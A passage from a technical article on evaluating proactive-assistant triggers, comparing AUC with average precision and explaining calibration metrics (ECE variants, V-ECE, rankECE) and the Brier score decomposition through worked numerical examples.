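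### Why McDermott and colleagues disagree

McDermott and colleagues reject the rule that class imbalance is a reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, which average precision estimates. Their first theorem puts both areas in the same form. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive case, FPR(t) the false positive rate with the threshold at t, and S the score of a randomly chosen opportunity. For continuous scores,

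**AUC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]**

**AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × E[FPR(t) / P(S > t)].**

E stands for the average over positive cases. The main difference is that AUPRC divides each false positive rate by P(S > t), the share of all opportunities at which the system would act, which McDermott and colleagues call the firing rate. The firing rate is small at high thresholds, so false positives there count for much more. The factor 1 − π is the same for every classifier tested on the same data, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

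Trigger A's failure to separate positive from negative cases within the top group accounts for less than 2% of the gap between its AUC and a perfect score, but 37% of the gap between its average precision and a perfect score.

The second theorem concerns ranking mistakes in which a negative case is placed directly above a positive one. Correcting any such mistake raises AUC by the same amount, but raises AUPRC more at higher scores. With 200 positive cases, moving a positive case from second place to first, above a negative one, raises average precision by 0.0025. The same correction at places 1,000 and 1,001, with 149 positive cases above them, raises it by less than 1/3,000 as much.

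McDermott and colleagues state this for every pair of mistakes, which is slightly too strong. Suppose a list of ten cases ranks four negatives first, then four positives, one negative and one positive. Correcting the lower mistake raises average precision by 0.011, and correcting the higher one raises it by 0.010. The gain depends on the precision at that point divided by the rank, so the rule holds whenever precision falls as the list gets longer, as it does in most useful rankings.

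Optimizing a metric that favours high scores can also favour some groups of people. McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups with base rates of 5% and 1%, starting from an AUC of about 0.85. In one version, they repeatedly fixed the mistake whose correction would most improve the chosen metric. In a more realistic version, they tried 15 slight random shuffles of the scores, kept the best result, and did this 25 times in all. Optimizing AUC improved the ranking in both groups. Optimizing AUPRC mostly improved the ranking in the group with the higher base rate, and in the second version the other group's AUC fell.

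The simulation was small. Its second version had 100 cases per group, so the rarer group had only about one positive case in each dataset. On four real datasets, the results were mixed when the groups had similar base rates, and the bias grew with the difference in base rates. For an assistant, choosing a trigger by average precision could favour users who often need help, such as beginners, over experts who rarely do.

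To find out how the rule had spread, McDermott and colleagues also searched over 1.5 million papers with the help of language models and found 424 that called AUPRC better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve for skewed data but don't say that the area under it is the better metric. The rule's popularity is therefore weak evidence for it.

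### True negatives and recent replies

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* adds that precision and recall ignore true negatives, which matter in medicine because sparing a healthy patient an operation is a benefit. It also finds "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" (AUROC is another name for AUC). The paper argues that AUPRC is lower on imbalanced data because it measures something different, not because AUC overstates how well a model separates the two classes.

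Neither precision nor recall counts true negatives, but anyone who knows the number of cases in each class of a fixed test set can calculate them from the two scores, provided recall is above zero. The information is lost only when someone reports precision without the number of opportunities, or compares average precision across different streams. Ignoring easy true negatives can even be an advantage for an assistant with many idle hours.

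*Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data* (Imani, Joudaki and colleagues, 2026) argues that AUC can hide important differences between classifiers when fewer than 3% of cases are positive and one type of error is worse than the other. It uses data on card fraud, protein location and ozone levels, with base rates from 0.17% to 2.9%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still calls AUC potentially deceptive under severe imbalance, because the false positive rate can be low even when there are many false positives. That is a good reason to report the number of false positives, but it doesn't show that AUC picks the wrong classifier.

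*Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve* (Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on 17,018 patients hospitalized with COVID-19 in Brazil. The model predicted which patients would need dialysis or similar treatment, and 9.5% of them did. AUC was 0.928, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model found only 37% of the patients who needed treatment, with a precision of 54%. The paper rightly concludes that AUC alone is not enough, but the low recall is largely a result of the threshold, which gives equal weight to a missed patient and a false alarm. Rebalancing the training data raised recall, lowered precision and barely changed AUC, much as lowering the threshold would have.

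Other recent work accepts part of each side's argument. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), on detecting early cancer of the oesophagus, agrees with McDermott and colleagues that neither area is generally better, and adds that neither measures the workload from false alarms. The Wolff-Parkinson-White study reports AUC but selects models by average precision because a screening tool acts on the highest-ranked cases, a reason that would apply at any base rate.

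### Which metric fits which use

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC when nobody yet knows how a trigger will be used, because it gives equal weight to corrections at every score. Once the use is known, developers also know which part of the ranking matters. Suppose they change trigger A only so that it ranks all 106 positive cases in its top group above the 94 negative ones. Average precision rises from 0.318 to 0.567, but AUC rises only from 0.861 to 0.864. Whether this is a large improvement depends on what the system is for.

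The new trigger is better when the budget of interventions is limited. A team that can investigate only 100 of the 10,000 cases would find about 53 positive cases with the old trigger and 100 with the new one. Average precision reflects this difference better than AUC does, though precision among the top 100 measures it directly. If the budget has to serve several groups fairly, McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC instead. But a good overall AUC doesn't guarantee that each group gets its share of interventions, so evaluators should also check each group's recall within the budget.

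Average precision is also preferable when false alarms are costly. McDermott and colleagues give the example of choosing only the most promising molecules for expensive laboratory tests. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) argues that neither area is suitable for systems with a firm limit on the share of actions that may be needless. For these systems, the useful figure is the highest recall within the limit. If at most 20% of actions may be needless, the old trigger A can't meet the limit at any threshold that produces actions, while the improved one can reach a recall of at least 0.53.

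The improvement may be worth nothing when a miss is much worse than a needless action. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01, and both versions act on everything in the top two groups and miss the same 44 positive cases at the bottom. McDermott and colleagues recommend AUC for such uses, including early cancer screening, because it gives full weight to mistakes at low scores. But AUC averages over thresholds that a screening system would never use, so the false positive rate at the required recall is more informative. Trigger A would have to act at every opportunity to catch more than 78% of positive cases.

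## Calibration and the expected calibration error

Triggers A and B have the same AUC and the same average precision, but only trigger A is calibrated. To define calibration exactly, write S for the score that a trigger gives to a random opportunity, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 for a positive case and 0 otherwise. A trigger is perfectly calibrated if

**P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s**

for every score s that it gives. Trigger A meets this condition in all three of its groups, and trigger B in none.

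### Four levels of calibration

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong.

Mean calibration requires only that the average probability equal the base rate. A simple check is to divide the observed number of positive cases by the expected number, which is the sum of all the probabilities. Trigger B's scores add up to about 2,660, but there are only 200 positive cases, so the ratio is 0.075. In a validation study of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the ratio was 1.23, so 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted.

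Weak calibration also requires the right amount of spread. To check it, an evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score:

log[P / (1 − P)] = a + b × log[s / (1 − s)].

If the slope b is below 1, the probabilities are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. If it is above 1, they are too close together. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right. Trigger B multiplies the true odds by about 49 in every group, so its slope is almost exactly 1 even though all its probabilities are too high.

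Moderate calibration, the condition given at the start of this section, is what most people mean by a calibrated model. Strong calibration requires the probabilities to be right for every combination of inputs. Suppose that in half of trigger A's middle group the user is writing code and 8% of cases are positive, and in the other half the user is reading email and 2% are positive. The average is still 5%, so the trigger is moderately calibrated. But a score of 0.05 is too low for coding and too high for email, and with a threshold of 0.06 the system would wrongly stay silent while the user is coding. The medical paper describes strong calibration as unattainable in practice and suggests checking calibration separately in important subgroups.

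### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram, also called a calibration plot, plots predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated trigger has all its points on the diagonal. Trigger B's three points, at (0.198, 0.005), (0.721, 0.05) and (0.982, 0.53), lie far below it.

Most classifiers give nearly every case a different score, so evaluators group similar scores into bins and plot one point or bar per bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) recommends placing each point at its bin's mean score instead of at the bin's centre. This matters a lot when few cases call for action. With ten bins of equal width, trigger A's lowest bin runs from 0 to 0.1 and holds 98% of all opportunities. Their mean score and their share of positive cases are both 0.0096. A point plotted at the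 bin's centre, 0.05, would make a perfectly calibrated trigger look as if it overestimated the probability fivefold.

The diagram also doesn't show how many cases each bar represents, as *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) notes. A bar for 200 opportunities looks just like a bar for 8,800.

### From the diagram to a single number

The expected calibration error is the average distance between a trigger's score and the true frequency at that score:

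**ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − S| ].**

For trigger A this is 0. For trigger B, the gaps in the three groups are 0.193, 0.671 and 0.452, and weighting them by the groups' shares of all opportunities gives

0.88 × 0.193 + 0.10 × 0.671 + 0.02 × 0.452 = 0.170 + 0.067 + 0.009 = 0.246.

The lowest group has the smallest gap but contributes the most to the ECE, because it contains 88% of the opportunities. Trigger B's scores are too high on average in every group, so its ECE equals its average score, 0.266, minus the base rate of 0.02.

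The true frequency at each score is unknown in practice, so evaluators estimate ECE from bins. With n cases in total, n_b of them in bin b, a mean score of s̄_b and a share of positive cases ȳ_b, the estimate is

**binned ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |ȳ_b − s̄_b|.**

Some researchers use squared gaps instead of absolute ones, and others report only the largest gap, which is 0.671 for trigger B.

### Two metrics with the same name

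Naeini and colleagues introduced the binned estimate in 2015 for two-class classifiers. Guo and colleagues then popularized a version for any number of classes, which compares the probability of the model's top class, called the confidence, with how often that class is correct. They used it to show that a 110-layer image classifier was far too confident, although it was more accurate than an old 5-layer one.

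With two classes, this top-label version can give a different answer from the original, positive-class version. Take 200 cases with two different scores:

| Cases | Score | Share positive | Positive-class gap | More probable class | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 10% | 0.1 | Negative | 0.8 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.8 | 70% | 0.1 | Positive | 0.8 | 70% |

The positive-class ECE is 0.1. The top-label ECE is 0, because all 200 cases have a confidence of 0.8 and fall in the same bin, where the average accuracy is 80%. The classifier's scores are too high in both groups, which makes it overconfident in its positive predictions and underconfident in its negative ones, and these errors cancel when the two groups share a bin.

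Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, calls it unfortunate that some papers, including the one by Guo and colleagues, apply the top-label version to problems with two classes. She adds that this version assumes the system always picks the more probable class. However, a system with a threshold of 0.1 acts on a case that scores 0.3, which the top-label version would treat as a negative prediction with 70% confidence. A trigger should use the positive-class version, because the threshold applies to the probability of a positive case.

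The two are also easy to mix up. The formula printed in *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* (2025) compares the accuracy of the yes-or-no prediction with the average probability of the positive class. This may be only a slip in the notation, but the formula would give trigger A an ECE of 0.96 even though trigger A is perfectly calibrated.

### Why estimates can be too high or too low

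Even a perfectly calibrated trigger gets a positive ECE on most test sets. Suppose a bin contains 10 cases, each with a true probability of 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Exactly five of them will be positive only about a quarter of the time, and the average gap between the observed share and 0.5 is about 0.12. Because ECE uses absolute values, a chance excess in one bin can't offset a chance shortfall in another. For a calibrated bin of n_b cases with probability p, the expected gap is roughly

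√( 2p(1 − p) / (π × n_b) ),

where π is the number 3.14 and not the base rate. At p = 0.5, this is 0.04 for 100 cases and 0.013 for 1,000.

Trigger A would have an average estimated ECE of about 0.0016 on new test sets of 10,000 opportunities and about 0.005 on new test sets of 1,000. An ECE of 0.005 is a quarter of the base rate. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) simulated models whose true calibration was known and found that this bias is worse for better calibrated models. Comparing ECE before and after recalibration on a small test set therefore tends to understate the improvement.

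Wide bins cause the opposite problem. If a trigger's scores are too high in one part of a bin and too low in another, the errors cancel in the bin's averages. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error. They also showed that for any set of bins and any classifier with continuous scores, some distribution of outcomes makes the binned error 0 and the true error, measured as a root mean square, at least 0.49. To test this in practice, they recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 images with different numbers of bins. With the usual 15 bins, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Using finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as large.

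*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a two-case example to show how abruptly ECE can change. Suppose that case a is never positive, case b always is, and both are equally common. A classifier that scores both at 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. If it scores a at 0.49 and b at 0.51 instead, the true frequencies at those scores are 0 and 1, so ECE rises from 0 to 0.49 even though each score changed by only 0.01. The second classifier is also more useful, because it ranks the cases perfectly. Binned ECE would still be 0 if both scores fell in the same bin.

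*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) expresses the bias of a binned estimate as the error from finite samples minus the error that cancels within bins, apart from a term that arises because its method uses bin midpoints. More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer cases in each bin, which adds noise. An evaluator who sees only the final number can't tell which effect is larger. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) also points out the need to account for both effects.

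### Choosing bins and correcting for noise

Equal-width bins divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same size, while equal-mass bins each contain the same number of cases. *Simulation-based inference via telescoping ratio estimation for trawl processes* prefers equal-mass bins because they are narrow where most of the scores lie, which reduces bias.

Both kinds of bin can hide calibration errors when a trigger has a low base rate. Ten equal-width bins put trigger A's two lower groups into one bin and leave seven or eight of the other nine empty. Ten equal-mass bins contain 1,000 opportunities each, so the top one mixes the 200 opportunities scored at 0.53 with 800 scored at 0.05. The system acts on those 200 at a threshold of 0.1, and errors in their scores could cancel against errors in the other 800. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing bin edges in advance, with one at the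 threshold.

Noise is easier to correct if the gaps are squared. Kumar and colleagues adopted a correction from meteorology that subtracts an estimate of the noise in each bin:

Σ (n_b / n) × [ (ȳ_b − s̄_b)² − ȳ_b(1 − ȳ_b) / (n_b − 1) ].

In the calibrated bin of 10 cases at p = 0.5, the expected squared gap is 0.25 / 10 = 0.025. The correction also has an expected value of 0.025, so the bin contributes nothing on average. The correction can't recover errors that cancel within a bin, and it doesn't work for absolute gaps. In 2022, Roelofs and colleagues instead used equal-mass bins and increased the number of bins for as long as the observed frequencies kept rising from one bin to the next.

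### V-ECE: estimating only the direction of the error

Two methods published in 2026 need no bins. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, start from the fact that ECE can be estimated without knowing the true frequency at each score. It is enough to know whether the frequency is above or below the score. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the test set at random into five parts.
2. Set one part aside. On the other four, fit a recalibration function, which predicts the outcome from the trigger's score alone.
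3. For each case in the part set aside, compare the function's output with the score. If the output is higher, record Y − S. If it is lower, record S − Y.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average all the recorded values. If the result is negative, report 0.

Trigger B scores 1,000 opportunities at 0.721. Almost any reasonable recalibration function gives an output below 0.721 for these, so the method records S − Y for each one. The 950 negative cases contribute 0.721 each and the 50 positive cases contribute −0.279 each. The average is 0.671, exactly the gap in this group. The result would be the same whether the function's output was 0.05, which is correct, or 0.4, which is far off.

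If the function gets the direction wrong, the recorded values average to the negative of the gap, which lowers the estimate. The estimate is therefore never too high on average, before any negative result is replaced by 0. Noise can't inflate it as it inflates a binned estimate, because the method measures the error on cases it didn't use to fit the function. A calibrated trigger has no gap, so its recorded values average zero.

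Berta and colleagues tested the method on 176 classifiers with two classes. To have a true ECE to compare with, they trained a separate model to predict outcomes from each classifier's scores, treated its predictions as the true frequencies and drew new labels from them at random. They did this three times per classifier:

| Estimator | Median ratio of estimate to true ECE | Share of estimates that were too high | Total error as a share of total true ECE |
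|---|---|---|---|
| V-ECE | 0.84 | 27% | 22% |
| 15 equal-mass bins | 1.21 | 75% | 28% |
| 15 equal-width bins | 1.33 | 88% | 34% |

V-ECE was only slightly more accurate. Most of the classifiers were well calibrated, with a median true ECE of 0.012, and no method works well when the error is that small. For squared gaps, the correction that Kumar and colleagues used did about as well as V-ECE, with a total error of 25%, compared with 77% for uncorrected equal-width bins. Equal-width bins were better than V-ECE at ranking the eight classifiers trained on each dataset from best to worst calibrated. An estimator can overestimate the error of every classifier and still rank them correctly.

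V-ECE can also split the error into overconfidence and underconfidence, but these terms are confusing for a trigger because Berta and colleagues define them relative to the more probable class. Trigger B's scores are all too high, yet 0.170 of its ECE of 0.246 counts as underconfidence and only 0.076 as overconfidence. In its lowest group, for example, a score of 0.198 means 80% confidence that a case is negative, when 99.5% of the cases are negative. For deciding when to act, it's clearer to report whether the predicted probability of a positive case is too high or too low.

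### Comparing neighbouring scores

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) estimates the average squared gap between score and true probability by comparing cases with similar scores. Suppose two independent cases both have score s and true probability p, and their outcomes are Y and Y′. The average of the product (Y − s)(Y′ − s) is then (p − s)². Squaring the error of a single case would not work, because the average would also include the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p).

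Real cases rarely have identical scores, so Chatterjee and Barber sort them by score and multiply the errors of neighbours:

**rankECE = (1/n) × Σ (y_i − s_i)(y_{i+1} − s_{i+1}),**

where the sum runs over the sorted cases from the first to the second-last. If several cases tie, the method averages over all the orders in which they could stand. For trigger A the result is practically 0. For trigger B it is 0.082, and the square root of that is 0.286. This is higher than the ECE of 0.246 because squaring gives more weight to the large gap in the middle group.

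The expected value of rankECE is never above the true average squared gap. It can be below it, but the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n if the gap changes gradually with the score. One of Chatterjee and Barber's examples shows the advantage over bins. The true probability switches back and forth 25 times across the range between 0.2 above the score and 0.2 below it, so the average squared gap is 0.04. With 10 bins, most of these errors cancel, and the binned value is at most 0.016 even with unlimited data. With 10,000 cases, the expected value of rankECE is at least 0.038.

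Chatterjee and Barber also tested four existing language models that judge whether product reviews are positive. They drew samples of 100 to 10,000 from a set of 50,000 Amazon reviews and compared each estimate with one from the full set. Their measure gave estimates close to the full-set ones for all four models. Using ten bins worked well for only two of the models, and making the number of bins proportional to the sample size gave estimates that stayed too high.

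No method can estimate calibration error reliably for every classifier. Chatterjee and Barber adapt an earlier proof to show that if a classifier can give any score in some interval around 0.5, then for any estimator and sample size, some distribution of outcomes makes the expected estimate of the average squared gap wrong by about 0.125. In principle, the true frequency could swing up and down between scores so close together that no test set would reveal it. Every estimate of ECE therefore relies on the assumption that similar scores have similar frequencies, which is reasonable for most triggers.

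### ECE when few cases call for action

When the base rate is low, a useless trigger can have a very low ECE. In the running example, 2% of the opportunities are positive cases, so a trigger that gives every opportunity a score of 0.02 has an ECE of 0. *JUCAL* (2026) and Ferrer both warn that a classifier can achieve a perfect ECE this way while ignoring its input. A trigger that always predicts 0 has an ECE equal to the base rate, 0.02 here. That would count as excellent in most papers, and it is far below trigger B's 0.246, even though only trigger B ranks the cases well.

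Errors also cancel easily when most scores fall in one bin. Suppose developers change trigger A so that it scores the first group, where 0.5% of cases are positive, at 0.0107, and the second group, where 5% are positive, at 0. The order of the two groups is now reversed. Both still fall in the lowest of ten equal-width bins, where the mean score and the share of positive cases are both 0.0096, so the binned ECE stays at 0. The true ECE is

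0.88 × |0.0107 − 0.005| + 0.10 × |0 − 0.05| = 0.005 + 0.005 = 0.01.

Even the true value looks harmless, but the change has serious effects at a threshold of 0.01. The system would act on 9,000 opportunities instead of 1,200 and miss 50 positive cases instead of 44. AUC does reveal the problem:

| Trigger | AUC | True ECE | ECE with ten equal-width bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.861 | 0 | 0 |
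| Trigger A with two groups reversed | 0.659 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Always predicts 0.02 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predicts 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Trigger B | 0.861 | 0.246 | 0.246 |

The newer methods would only partly help. V-ECE should detect the error if its recalibration function can decrease as the score rises, which the default function can do because it includes decision trees. Chatterjee and Barber's statistical test for perfect calibration would usually miss the error. With 10,000 opportunities and scores like these, the test's statistic, rankECE, must reach about 0.0006 to be significant at the 5% level, but its expected value here is about 0.0003.

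ECE also gives little weight to the scores that lead to action, because there are few of them. Suppose trigger A were correct in its two lower groups but scored the top group at 0.95 instead of 0.53. Its ECE would be 0.02 × 0.42 = 0.0084, less than half that of a trigger that always predicts 0. At a threshold of 0.75, the system would act on all 200 opportunities in the top group when it should never act. The calibration error averaged over only those 200 opportunities is 0.42.

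Easy negative cases lower ECE just as they raise AUC. If the test set includes the 9,800 negative cases from the user's lunch break and trigger B scores them all at 0.047, its ECE falls from 0.246 to 0.147, although its probabilities during working hours are as wrong as before.

One response is to report calibration separately for each class. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) did this for models that predict patients' medical conditions and found much larger errors for the positive class, regardless of the number of bins. But if an evaluator sorts cases by their true label, even a perfectly calibrated classifier looks miscalibrated on the positive ones. Trigger A's average score is 0.29 among its 200 positive cases and 0.014 among its 9,800 negative ones, so its scores appear to be off by 0.71 and 0.014 respectively. The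 larger gap reflects how hard the positive cases are to recognise, not a fault in calibration. Evaluators can avoid this problem by splitting cases by score, or by something known before the outcome, such as the application in use.

### What to report instead of ECE alone

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* calls calibration plots with confidence intervals the key tool for assessing calibration. It warns against relying on a statistical test, because a small study can miss serious errors and a very large one can flag trivial ones. A plot also shows where the probabilities are too high or too low, which a single number can't. The number of cases behind each point should appear beside it. For trigger B, the same information fits in a table:

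| Trigger B's score | Opportunities | Positive cases | Observed share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.198 | 8,800 | 44 | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.7% |
| 0.721 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.8% to 6.5% |
| 0.982 | 200 | 106 | 53% | 46% to 60% |

Every score lies far above its interval, so chance can't explain the gaps. When most scores are below 0.1, a logarithmic scale on both axes keeps the points from crowding into one corner of the plot.

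Like the standard errors for AUC, these intervals are too narrow when opportunities are not independent. An evaluator can allow for this by bootstrapping whole work sessions instead of single opportunities. Lane also describes consistency resampling, which draws new scores from the test set and then draws new labels at random according to an assumed relation between score and frequency. If the assumed frequency equals the score, the resampled ECEs are those a perfectly calibrated trigger would get by chance on a test set of that size. An observed ECE of 0.005 on 1,000 opportunities would then be no evidence that trigger A is miscalibrated.

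A paper that reports ECE should state whether it is the positive-class or top-label version, how the bins were chosen and how many there were. It should also give the base rate, since that is the ECE of a trigger that always predicts 0. Ferrer would use calibration metrics only to decide whether a classifier needs recalibration, not to choose between classifiers. The trigger that always predicts 0.02 is a good argument for her position.

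For a system that acts at a fixed threshold, calibration matters most near that threshold. If a trigger gives 0.95 where 0.99 would be right, a system with a threshold of 0.1 acts either way. If it gives 0.12 where 0.04 would be right, the system acts when it should not. According to the medical paper, miscalibration at the threshold can make using a model worse than treating everyone or no one.

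Checking calibration near the threshold takes many labelled cases. To estimate the frequency of positive cases to within two percentage points at a threshold of 0.1, an evaluator needs about 860 opportunities with scores close to 0.1. If only 1% of all opportunities score in that range, the evaluator has to collect about 86,000, which takes more than eight working weeks of use for an assistant that checks 240 times an hour. The labelling remains manageable because only the opportunities that score near the threshold need labels.

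## The Brier score and what it adds together

AUC is blind to calibration, and ECE is nearly blind to ranking. The Brier score responds to both. It is the mean squared difference between the trigger's score s and the outcome y (1 or 0):

**BS = (1/n) × Σ (s_i − y_i)².**

A positive case that scores 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and one that scores 0.1 adds 0.81. The best possible Brier score is 0 and the worst is 1.

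*Verification of forecasts expressed in terms of probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score for weather forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. Under the scoring systems of the time, forecasters could often score better by forecasting something other than what they expected, and Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. His original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42 (0.21).

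### Why the true probability gets the best score

Suppose an opportunity has a true probability p of being a positive case, and the trigger reports s. The squared error is (1 − s)² with probability p and s² with probability 1 − p, so its expected value is

p(1 − s)² + (1 − p)s² = s² − 2ps + p = **(s − p)² + p(1 − p).**

The term p(1 − p) doesn't depend on s, and (s − p)² is zero only when s = p. Reporting the true probability is therefore the only way to minimise the expected score, which makes the Brier score a strictly proper scoring rule. Hoessly (2025) points out in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* that reporting a probability 0.1 too high or too low adds 0.01 to the expected score, whatever the true probability is.

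The Brier score has to square the errors because absolute errors can reward a trigger for understating probabilities. If a case has probability p of being positive and receives score s, the expected absolute difference between score and outcome is p + s(1 − 2p). When p is below one half, this falls as s approaches 0. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, use this linear score as an example of one that rewards dishonest forecasts. The problem is severe when few cases are positive. Trigger A has a mean absolute error of 0.028, and a trigger that always predicts 0 has one of 0.020, so an evaluator who used this metric would choose the trigger that never acts.

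### Miscalibration, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the Brier score into three parts. The derivation can reuse the algebra above. Put all opportunities with the same score in one group. Let w_k be group k's share of all opportunities, s_k its score and ȳ_k its share of positive cases. The mean squared error within the group is

(s_k − ȳ_k)² + ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k).

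The average of ȳ_k over all opportunities is the base rate π, so the average of the second term is

Σ w_k ȳ_k(1 − ȳ_k) = π(1 − π) − Σ w_k(ȳ_k − π)².

Putting the two together gives

**BS = Σ w_k(s_k − ȳ_k)² − Σ w_k(ȳ_k − π)² + π(1 − π),**

or miscalibration minus resolution plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared gap between score and observed frequency. (Meteorologists call it "reliability", although a high value is bad.) Resolution measures how far the groups' frequencies lie from the base rate, and it lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on the base rate, so it is the same for every trigger tested on the same data.

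The two triggers sort the opportunities into the same groups and so have the same resolution. Trigger B's scores before rounding are 0.1976, 0.7206 and 0.9822, which gives:

| Share of opportunities | Share positive | Miscalibration, A | Miscalibration, B | Resolution, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.0326 | 0.0002 |
| 10% | 5% | 0 | 0.0450 | 0.0001 |
| 2% | 53% | 0 | 0.0041 | 0.0052 |
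| **Total** | | **0** | **0.0817** | **0.0055** |

With a base rate of 2%, uncertainty is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The Brier scores are therefore

- trigger A: 0 − 0.0055 + 0.0196 = **0.0141**
- trigger B: 0.0817 − 0.0055 + 0.0196 = **0.0958**

Almost all the resolution comes from the 200 opportunities in the top group, the only ones whose frequency is far from 2%.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the three parts more simply, using the Brier scores of three sets of probabilities: the trigger's own scores, the observed frequency at each of those scores, and the base rate for every case. Miscalibration is the first Brier score minus the second, resolution is the third minus the second, and uncertainty is the third. Replacing trigger B's scores with the observed frequencies turns it into trigger A, so B's miscalibration is 0.0958 − 0.0141,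 which is how much recalibration could lower B's Brier score.

The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always repair miscalibration but can't improve resolution. A developer whose trigger has a bad Brier score should therefore find out which part of the score is responsible before collecting new data or training a new model.

### Continuous scores and the bin-free version

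Murphy's formula needs many cases at each score. If every case has a different score, each group contains one case, its observed frequency is 0 or 1, and the trigger appears to have perfect resolution. Evaluators usually group scores into bins to avoid this, but then the three parts no longer add up to the Brier score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, showed that the missing amount is the variance of the scores within bins minus twice their covariance with the outcomes within bins. In their example of 4,928 sea surface temperature forecasts, the three parts added up to as much as 25% more than the true score when there were few bins.

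The choice of bins also matters. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2021), in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, examined 92 daily rain forecasts for Niamey in Niger and got drastically different reliability diagrams with nine, ten and eleven bins. Their alternative, called CORP, lets the data determine the groups, on the assumption that a higher score should never mean a lower frequency of positive cases:

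1. Sort the cases by score and give each one its own outcome, 0 or 1, as its estimated frequency.
2. Wherever the estimate falls from one group to the next, merge the two groups and use their joint share of positive cases.
3. Repeat until the estimates never fall.

This is the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm, and no other non-decreasing set of estimates gives a better Brier score on the same data. The three parts then follow by subtraction, as in Siegert's version. They always add up exactly, and miscalibration and discrimination (the CORP name for resolution) are never negative. If the observed frequencies already rise with the score, as they do for triggers A and B, the results are the same as Murphy's. On a small test set the algorithm also fits some noise, so even a calibrated trigger will usually show a little miscalibration.

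The Niamey forecasts show why the parts are worth having:

| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European ensemble | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 | 0.244 |
| European ensemble, statistically corrected | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 | 0.244 |
| Statistical model using past data only | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 | 0.244 |

The ensemble comes from what Dimitriadis and colleagues call the world's leading system, yet it scored worse than always forecasting the base rate would have, mostly because it was poorly calibrated. Correction removed nearly three quarters of the miscalibration but also reduced discrimination somewhat, so the Brier score improved by less than the miscalibration fell.

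### Why the discrimination part is not AUC

Like AUC, CORP's discrimination term stays the same when a strictly increasing function is applied to all the scores. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) suggests it as an alternative to AUC. But the same change to a ranking can affect one measure much more than the other. Two modified versions of trigger A from earlier sections show this, one with its two lower groups reversed and one with its top group perfectly ranked.

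| Trigger | AUC | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger A | 0.861 | 0.0055 |
| Two lower groups reversed | 0.659 | 0.0053 |
| Top group perfectly ranked | 0.864 | 0.0105 |

Reversing the lower groups sharply lowers AUC because it puts thousands of negative cases above positive ones. It hardly affects discrimination, because both groups have frequencies within three percentage points of the base rate, so merging them loses little. Sorting the top group barely changes AUC but nearly doubles discrimination, because cases in a group with a frequency of 53% can now get probabilities close to 0 or 1.

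Unlike AUC, discrimination also depends on the base rate, and the same ranking removes a smaller share of the uncertainty when positive cases are rare. If trigger A's base rate were 50%, its discrimination after recalibration would be 0.122 out of a possible 0.25, or 49%. At a base rate of 2%, it is 0.0055 out of a possible 0.0196, or 28%.

### Rare positive cases and the skill score

In the running example, a trigger that always predicts 0 has a Brier score of 0.02, the same as its ECE. It again looks far better than trigger B, which scores 0.0958. With a base rate of 0.1%, always predicting 0 would score 0.001.

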